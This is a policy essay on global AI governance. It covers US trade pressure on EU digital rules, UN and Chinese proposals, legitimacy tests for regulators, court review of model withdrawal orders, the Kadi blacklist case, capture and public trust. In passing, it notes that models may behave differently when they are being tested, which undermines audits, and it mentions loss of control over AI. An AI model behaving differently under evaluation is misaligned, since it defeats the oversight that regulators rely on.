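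Governments can also copy EU law, but so far few have done so for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues say the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI, and that many likely imitators have turned to lighter rules or to deals with the United States and China. South Korea is a partial exception. Its law, in force since January 2026, regulates high-impact uses and sets a computing threshold. Europe also has little bargaining power as a producer, because it has few leading AI companies and makes few advanced chips.

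### Tariffs, trade inquiries and visa bans

The United States can make it hard for the EU to enforce its laws, even when the EU is legally in the right. This happened when the EU tried to charge airlines for the carbon emissions of every flight to or from its airports, including the part outside Europe. The Court of Justice upheld the scheme in December 2011. China then held up orders for Airbus planes, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from taking part. In November 2012, the EU announced that it would suspend the charge for flights to and from other continents.

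The second Trump administration has put similar pressure on the EU's digital laws and on Canada:

| Date | American action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules hurt American companies | The Commission delayed its decisions on Apple and Meta, then fined both in April |
| June 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
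| August 2025 | The US agreed to cap tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent, and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" | The EU kept its main digital laws |
| September 2025 | Trump threatened a trade inquiry, which can lead to tariffs, over a €2.95 billion fine on Google | The Commission did not withdraw the fine |
| December 2025 | After a €120 million fine on X, the US threatened to restrict European service companies and barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from the country | The fine stood, and the Commission fined Google again in July 2026 |

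American pressure worked quickly on Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. The EU gave up much less, but the timing and severity of enforcement are easier to influence than the law itself. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's recent turn from safety towards competitiveness partly to fear of an American backlash, along with industry lobbying and worries about growth.

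None of these disputes was mainly about the AI Act. An order to withdraw OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model would be a much bigger provocation than a fine on X, so the Commission should expect retaliation and prepare for it. It could publish the evidence behind an order and treat American, European and Chinese companies alike. It could also agree with member states in advance on how to respond to tariffs.

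### Member states against the Commission

EU governments have resisted losing control too. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a particular interest because Mistral is based there, and President Macron said it was a bad idea to regulate things that Europe would then no longer invent. The final law kept binding duties, although Wilkinson and colleagues say that French and German lobbying weakened them. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024.

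The national governments' complaint is reasonable, because they answer to voters for jobs and public safety, while the Commission could shut down a national company's main product. In the Omnibus talks, Italy, Germany and the others that resisted a stronger AI Office won their exceptions for sensitive fields. France and Germany had also asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, and got a slightly longer one.

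But for the largest models, national control would mostly mean control by another country's regulator. Under EU privacy law, the country where a company has its European headquarters usually takes the lead in supervising it. If the AI Act worked that way, Ireland would supervise many American developers, and Germany would have less influence than it has now through the AI Board. France would gain, since it could supervise Mistral, but the other governments would have to trust it not to go easy on a national favourite.

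Member states have good reasons to keep their police, courts and armies out of the Commission's control, but weaker reasons to take back the supervision of general-purpose models. The Omnibus divides responsibilities in roughly this way.

### Rules that could freeze poorer countries out

Several African governments fear that the countries now ahead in AI will stay ahead. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. A treaty that limited new data centres or large training runs could lock that gap in place, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons.

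Gomes makes a related case for open-weight models. A country without advanced chips can download a model trained elsewhere and adapt it to local languages and laws. If governments restricted these downloads, such a country would have to rent AI from foreign companies. It would have few alternatives, according to the figures he cites. China and the United States together have 49 cloud regions with AI processors, and all other countries together have 52. Kratsios raises the same worry to argue against regulation, saying that a focus on speculative risks isolates developing countries. His remedy is for them to buy American technology, which would instead make them dependent on American suppliers.

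Whether a rule would freeze anyone out depends on what it forbids and at what size. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of full speed performs about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a week, and renting one cost roughly $2 an hour in 2025. A training run at the AI Act's threshold would therefore cost about:

10²⁵ ÷ (2.5 × 10²⁰) = 40,000 chip-weeks

40,000 × 168 hours × $2 ≈ $13 million

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban most training above 10²⁴ operations. A training run of that size costs about $1.3 million, which Kenya or Vietnam could afford. The AI Act would allow them to train such a model and would impose duties only if they sold it in Europe. The proposed ban would stop a well-funded university in Nairobi as well as OpenAI. It would need to come with something in return for poorer countries, such as low-cost use of approved models or a share of public computing power.

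Most of the governments that raise this objection want more international rules. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Security Council for a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies have over everyone else. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, has called for frameworks that include its members fairly. These governments' support would probably depend more on what access to AI they got in exchange than on the details of inspections.

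### What China offers

China has become the main advocate of that demand. At the UN it calls for AI to stay under human control, for rules based on broad consensus, and for an end to US technology barriers against it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen on the day Trump rejected global rules. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that the "Xiong'an Vision", a Chinese document of October 2026, favours UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

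China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries had signed its founding agreement. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which suggests it will share technology and training rather than carry out inspections.

The vote in Mills's title shows how far this support goes. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. The draft affirms the UN's role as a place to discuss civilian AI, and the United States and the EU both objected to it (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). With 47 abstentions, fewer than half of the countries taking part voted for it, even though it didn't provide for inspectors. If the full Assembly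 treated a text like this as an important question, it would need two-thirds of the votes for or against, and this draft received 58 percent.

China gives up little by supporting UN rules as long as those rules require consensus and leave its laboratories closed. Like the United States, it objects to technology barriers mainly when other countries impose them, and its own controls are growing. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover running a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to send restricted weights to a foreign testing institute.

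### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better-designed summits won't end this deadlock. The United States and China put national advantage first, smaller powers want access to AI more than they want rules, and companies know far more than the governments that might regulate them. Rapid progress may become possible only when a disaster, such as a financial collapse, the misuse of an autonomous weapon or a loss of control over an AI system, makes inaction unacceptable.

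Their examples are the nuclear safety agreements that followed the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They want governments to prepare for a disaster, though they don't hope for one. Preparation would include drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly, agreeing on "red lines" in advance, setting up emergency contacts between rivals, and giving public AI institutes a formal role in a crisis. They cite COVID-19 as a warning that a shock can further divide governments that are unprepared.

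The examples support inspections less than they first appear to. Within five months of Chernobyl, countries had agreed to tell one another about nuclear accidents and to help afterwards. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments review each other's reports, but nobody has the right to enter a reactor. Even a very large disaster led to more openness but no outside control. The break-outs of summer 2026 were much smaller and have not softened the American position on international bodies, although Trump now talks about managing AI's dangers.

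PassBlue's counter-example is the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union helped to found without a new disaster to force them. But the two rivals had already failed to agree on a more ambitious plan. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities, inspect for cheating, and punish offenders without any veto. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while only the United States had nuclear bombs. The IAEA, which both countries later accepted, required far less of them than the 1946 plan would have.

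The nuclear case therefore partly supports both arguments. Rivals founded a modest agency without a crisis, and governments later strengthened its inspections after shocks such as the one in Iraq. For AI, this suggests creating a body now to count chips, collect incident reports and train inspectors, and drafting stronger powers in advance as an optional protocol. The body would be of some use even without a crisis, and if one came, governments would already have a text and a trained staff.

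### Which objections defeat a proposal

An objection defeats a plan if the country raising it can block the plan and no redesign would satisfy that country. The national security objection defeats any plan that includes military AI or lets the UN restrict an American or Chinese model without its government's consent. It also defeats Scher and colleagues' agreement for now, because that agreement needs both the American and Chinese governments to want it. A change of president or a serious accident could alter this, but drafters can't count on either.

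The risk of spying is a decisive objection only to plans that would give model weights to a rival's inspectors. It does not rule out Trager and colleagues' system of certified national regulators, or a treaty limited to chips and the reporting of training runs. Poorer countries' objections could keep a treaty from getting the members it needs, but drafters can answer them with higher thresholds and guaranteed access to AI.

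The objections do not prevent the EU from using its powers, since it can already use them without American consent and its own governments voted for them. They do affect how much opposition the EU will face when it uses them, so the Commission would be wise to choose a first case with strong evidence and an obvious danger to Europeans.

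## Legitimacy: who decides, who answers for it and who can appeal

A government that drops its sovereignty objections can still ask what entitles an international body to give orders. A body is legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. Having that right is different from being obeyed. Shopkeepers may pay protection money to a gang that has no right to it, and a regulator may still have the right to inspect a company that ignores it.

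*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes the right to rule from the widespread belief that a body has that right. A body can have one without the other, but it needs both to work well, because people who accept its authority have a reason to follow even the decisions they dislike.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being perfectly just. Governments disagree about what is just, so if each supported only its own ideal institution, they would have no common institution.

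### Why governments' signatures are not enough

The simplest theory is that an international body is legitimate if states agreed to create it. Buchanan and Keohane reject this because many governments don't represent their people, and a dictator who signs a treaty cannot pass on a right he never had. A small democracy may also have little real choice about joining. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Trade Organization, which a poor country can't stay out of without serious disadvantage.

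When an AI treaty relies on trade bans, countries that would lose more by staying out are more likely to sign, but their signatures are weaker evidence that they agree with it. If Ghana joined only because its hospitals would otherwise lose their AI services, its consent would add little to the treaty's legitimacy.

Consent by democracies counts for more but is still not sufficient. Voters choose a parliament, which supports a government, which sends diplomats, who appoint officials, who direct inspectors. This leaves voters with almost no control over the inspectors. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners, who can't vote in their elections. A world parliament would avoid both problems in theory, but there is no worldwide electorate or shared public debate to support one.

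Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for judging whether an international body is legitimate. Democratic states that respect rights should continue to consent to the body. It should not persist in serious violations of human rights, should achieve more than any realistic alternative, and should follow its own rules and pursue its own goals. It should also give outsiders enough information to judge all this and to argue for changes, including changes to whom it answers. A body that falls short on one of these may still be legitimate if the alternative is much worse.

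Openness is especially important because outsiders often cannot directly check whether an institution meets the other standards of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer has good reason to suspect a fault without knowing what it is.

### A checklist for AI

The philosophers Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2022 that debates about governing AI focus too much on good outcomes and too little on who decides. They hold that global AI governance must be at least minimally democratic to be legitimate, and that much of the existing governance is not.

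*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies six tests from political theory to six existing arrangements. The tests include whether people can understand the reasons for a decision and challenge it, and whether someone can correct the AI system. Rost rates the US medical device regulator "strong" on accountability because it publishes summaries of its decisions, hears from outside advisers and can order recalls. Across the six arrangements, the ability to correct systems scored better than the public's ability to understand and challenge decisions. Rost did all the rating alone and presents this pattern as a hypothesis.

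Rost adds that even publishing everything about an audit may not let outsiders check its conclusion, because models may behave differently when they are being tested. A regulator that bans a model would need to explain what its tests found and why it trusts them.

The table combines these ideas into six questions for anyone who drafts or judges a proposal.

| Test | Question | European Commission | United Nations |
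|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did those bound by the powers agree to them? | Elected governments and the European Parliament passed the AI Act | Every member accepted the Charter, but many governments are not democratic |
| Representation | Do the people who bear the costs have a say? | EU citizens do, foreign users don't | Governments do, unequally, and affected people mostly don't |
| Competence | Can the body do the job well? | Yes, but for very few models at a time | It has scientists but no AI inspectors |
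| Openness | Does it publish its reasons and evidence? | It gives the company reasons but need not publish test results | The panel publishes reports, while the Security Council negotiates mostly in private |
| Review | Can someone independent overturn a decision in time? | Yes for fines, often too late for withdrawals | No court can annul a Security Council decision |
| End of mandate | Do the powers lapse unless someone renews them? | No, though legislators can amend or repeal the Act | Only if the resolution sets an end date |

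A body doesn't have to score perfectly, but if it is weak in one row, drafters should be stricter about the others. A body that can restrict AI needs stronger review than one that only writes reports.

### The Commission as investigator and judge

The European Commission investigates AI companies, decides whether they broke the law and sets their fines. In a criminal trial, the detective can't also be the judge. Officials who have spent two years building a case may find it hard to admit that it is weak.

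A company can answer the Commission's findings before any fine, then challenge the fine in court. The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, including the power to cancel, reduce or increase them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in 2011, when the drug company Menarini complained that Italy's competition authority had both investigated and fined it. The court found no breach of the right to a fair trial because Italian courts had been able to review the fine fully.

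This works well for fines, but unlimited jurisdiction does not extend to an order to withdraw a model. Judges can annul such an order but not rewrite it. They would check the facts and the reasoning, but EU courts usually give the Commission some discretion on complicated technical questions. A company therefore has weaker protection against losing the European market than against a fine, even though losing the market would cost it more.

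Appeals also protect companies better than the public. If the Commission ignored a dangerous model, a hospital under attack could complain but would find it very hard to sue. EU law lets people challenge an institution's inaction mainly when the institution owed them a decision personally. Drafters could fix this by giving people who report serious harm a right to a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days, and a right to challenge a refusal.

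### Whether review comes fast enough

Companies first challenge Commission decisions in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026) show that in 2025 competition cases took an average of 25 months, or 32.5 months if they ended in a judgment. An appeal to the higher court took another 15.1 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). A company that went through both courts could wait:

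32.5 + 15.1 = 47.6 months, or almost four years

The company that earns €500 million a month in the EU would lose about €16 billion in 32.5 months if the withdrawn model were the only thing it sold there. That is roughly 18 times the largest possible fine. It would more likely release a new model within months, and the judges would then be ruling on a product that nobody wanted any more.

The parcel company UPS won a case like this too late. In January 2013 the Commission stopped it from buying a Dutch rival, TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of prices. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017 because the Commission had never shown UPS the final version of that model. By then FedEx had bought TNT. UPS sued for €1.7 billion in damages and lost. A provider whose AI model was withdrawn would surely cite this case if the Commission had changed its analysis of the test results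 without showing the provider the changes.

A company can also ask the court to suspend an order while the case continues. In 2025 the General Court closed 39 such requests, across all types of case, and granted one. The company must show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm, and judges rarely count lost sales, because money can in principle compensate for them. In September 2023 Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish a database of advertisements, but a higher judge cancelled the suspension six months later.

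A third possibility is the expedited procedure, which puts a case ahead of others. Between 2021 and 2025 the General Court granted 11 requests for it and refused 85. The court expedited a case about ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gave judgment in eight months.

Eight months is still a long wait for a ruling on an AI model, but much shorter than 32. The General Court can also choose this procedure without a request, which it did six times in those five years, all in 2021 and 2022. It should use it for every order that takes a model off the market. The judges would have less time to study the evidence, so the Commission would need to file its test results in a form that they and their experts could check quickly.

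Slow court review doesn't make the Commission's power illegitimate, because if a model is helping people attack hospitals, patients shouldn't have to wait for a judgment to be protected. But the delay strengthens the case for narrow, temporary orders, which do less damage if the Commission is wrong.

### Who speaks at the UN

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Security Council gives a veto to five of the countries that won the Second World War, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Neither arrangement reflects who builds AI, who uses it or who would suffer most if it went wrong.

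Equal votes protect small countries from being ignored, and the veto keeps powerful ones in the organisation. But Buchanan and Keohane argue that a body loses legitimacy if its procedures stop it from pursuing its stated goals. They apply this to the Security Council, whose procedures may leave it unable to stop mass atrocities. A Council that promised to protect the world from dangerous AI but could never act against an American or Chinese company would have the same defect.

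Choosing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI shows how hard it is to make even an advisory body acceptable to everyone. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, and Guterres proposed the final list. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* explains that the rules required a balance of gender and region, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

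In the vote that the United States demanded in February 2026, the Assembly had to accept or reject all 40 names together. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The 117 votes in favour were a huge majority of those cast but came from only 61 percent of the Assembly's 193 members, because 72 recorded no vote. Many delegations miss votes for ordinary reasons, so this isn't evidence that those 72 objected.

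The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained because of an expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Voting on the whole list prevents governments from removing scientists they dislike one at a time, but it leaves no simple way to deal with a real conflict of interest. Publishing each member's declaration of interests would help. Britain's delegate made a similar suggestion, asking the panel to publish its rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

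Poorer countries are well represented in the Assembly, but a vote is of limited use to a government without specialists to read a technical draft. A treaty could fund advisers who work for those governments, not for the inspectorate. An AI agency that relied on American and Chinese money could also end up answering mainly to those two countries. Buchanan and Keohane describe the World Bank as highly accountable, but mainly to the rich countries that provide its money.

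People harmed by AI have less say than poor countries do, because only governments vote. The World Bank's Inspection Panel offers a partial solution. Since 1993, people who believe a Bank-financed project has harmed them have been able to complain to this independent panel. An AI agency could set up a similar panel for, say, Kenyan families who lost their savings to a fraud that used a model the agency had passed as safe. A complaint might not recover their money, but it would make someone outside the agency examine how the model had passed.

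### The Kadi case

The best-known dispute about an international blacklist concerns Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his money, and the EU did so through a regulation. Kadi denied the accusation, but nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

He sued in Luxembourg and lost the first round in 2005. The lower court said that it could hardly review the regulation at all, because EU countries had to obey the Security Council. The higher court reversed this on 3 September 2008, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008). It reasoned in three steps:

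1. EU judges cannot review a Security Council resolution, but they can review the EU law that carries it out.
2. Every EU law must respect fundamental rights, even if the UN required the EU to pass it.
3. This regulation violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to a court and to his property, because nobody had told him the evidence or let him answer it, even after the freeze.

The judges accepted that the EU could freeze Kadi's money without warning and explain afterwards, because a warning would have let him move it. They also accepted that security might justify keeping some of the evidence secret. They left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes before Kadi could withdraw anything.

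The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his money frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The Security Council committee removed his name in October 2012, 11 years after listing him. The European Court of Justice (2013) then rejected the appeals against his second victory, because the authorities had not backed up their accusations with evidence.

The case also changed UN procedure. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or one of them sends the matter to the full Council. The Council can still overrule the Ombudsperson, and people on most other UN lists have no such reviewer.

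### What a UN list of banned AI systems would need

Suppose the Security Council listed a model that could help people make nerve gas, and told every country to block it. The EU would have to pass its own law to do so, and the developer could challenge that law just as Kadi did. If the UN had given no reasons, the EU would have none to show the judges, and could lose. It would then have to choose between disobeying its own court and disobeying the Security Council. To avoid that, the UN procedure would need to provide:

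- **An exact description:** UN lists have caused trouble for people who merely share a name with someone on them. A digital fingerprint identifies one version of a model exactly, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so the listing would also have to define close copies.
- **Prompt reasons:** The UN could act without warning if the developer might otherwise copy the weights, but should send its reasons within days.
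- **Evidence the developer can answer:** The developer needs the test conditions and results. Details that would help someone make nerve gas could go to a reviewer and to lawyers with security clearance.
- **An independent reviewer:** The reviewer should be able to order new tests and remove a model from the list, and should decide within weeks. The developer, and businesses that depend on the model, should both be able to apply.
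- **Exceptions:** Kadi could draw on frozen money for rent and medical bills. A hospital that used the listed model might need 60 days to replace it.
- **An end date:** The listing should lapse after a year unless someone renews it.

The end date is the hardest to get right. A single permanent member could use its veto to end a listing if renewal needed a Council vote, or to keep it in place indefinitely if removal needed one. The reviewer should therefore decide on renewal, but the permanent members would be very reluctant to give up that control.

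### Capture by large companies

A regulator is "captured" when it starts to serve the companies it supervises, which can happen without bribery. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking of the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found in 2020 that this system had created conflicts of interest and weakened oversight. AI regulators face a similar risk because AI companies have most of the experts, computers and test results.

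Companies can also influence the rules before anyone enforces them. When the EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose models, the providers had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Campaign groups complained that this gave the providers privileged access. The drafters needed to know what was technically possible, but they could have met the critics just as often and published notes of all these meetings.

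Strict rules are also vulnerable to capture, because large companies can benefit from them. If meeting a licence's conditions cost €10 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a company with €100 million in sales, but only about 0.03 percent for one with €30 billion. A high threshold spares small developers this cost, which is another reason to apply the strictest duties only to the largest models.

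Buchanan and Keohane rely on outsiders such as campaign groups to watch the officials. They argue that officials behave better when they can't predict which facts outsiders have and might put together. This works only if the outsiders are independent. A think tank that depends on grants from AI companies is a poor watchdog, so an AI agency could set aside a small part of its fees for critics and let a separate body choose who gets the money.

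### Too much power in one body

The opposite worry is that a global AI agency might become too strong. It could hold every leading company's secrets and have the power to stop any of them. A government that gained control of the agency could use it to hold back rivals. Even without a takeover, a single mistake by the agency would affect the whole world.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw lessons from the history of other international bodies. A central organisation can avoid duplicated work and stop countries from picking whichever forum suits them. It can also be slow and brittle, and it may have to weaken its rules to get enough members. They warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than several overlapping ones, because it is hard to replace.

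Two separate inspectorates would be one safeguard. If each missed a dangerous model one time in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it one time in 25. But if each wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe models, and either could ban a model alone, almost 10 percent of safe models would face a ban. A better rule would let either inspectorate order a short pause but require both to agree on a longer one. Their mistakes would be related if they used the same tests, so each should design its own.

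Drafters can also limit the agency's powers. It should not build advanced models itself or keep copies of weights after an audit. A different body should decide on long restrictions, even though this takes more time. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments would control nearly everything, and no court could overrule them. That might be effective, but it would provide little representation or review.

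### Whom the public trusts

Opinion surveys measure whether people believe a body has the right to rule, not whether it does. The largest one on this subject is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Pew surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and Americans separately. It asked how much they trusted each of four authorities to regulate the use of AI effectively. These are the medians for the 25 countries, with the figures for people's own countries from IT-Online:

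| Authority | Trust it | Don't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| The EU | 53% | 34% |
| The United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Across non-member countries, a median of 48 percent of people trust the EU on AI, with majorities in Nigeria, Indonesia and Canada. Americans trust the EU about as much as their own country, at 43 and 44 percent. These figures weaken the claim that foreigners see the EU as an intruder, although people who like the EU are also more likely to trust it on AI. Inside the EU, about seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trust it on AI, but only about four in ten do in Greece and Italy.

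Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. That is 13 points below Pew's figure. The surveys used different samples, but some people may also think their government could regulate AI effectively but doubt that it would do so responsibly.

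*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. Both publics might therefore accept an inspectorate staffed by neutral countries more easily than a team of American and Chinese inspectors. Respect for a country's technology doesn't seem to bring trust. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy. In 11 of those countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead in AI, but people did not trust China to the same degree.

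People do not overwhelmingly trust companies either. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. On average, 47 percent agreed that companies that use AI can be trusted to protect their personal data, and 43 percent disagreed. Agreement ranged from 74 percent in India to 26 percent in France. The question was about privacy, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people would trust a company to decide that its own model was safe.

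Pew didn't ask about the UN, and "regulating" AI could mean anything from labelling chatbots to banning them. A person who trusts the EU in general might be furious if it withdrew the model she uses at work. A more useful survey would describe a specific danger, name the body that would act, and ask whether people would accept its decision if their own government disagreed.
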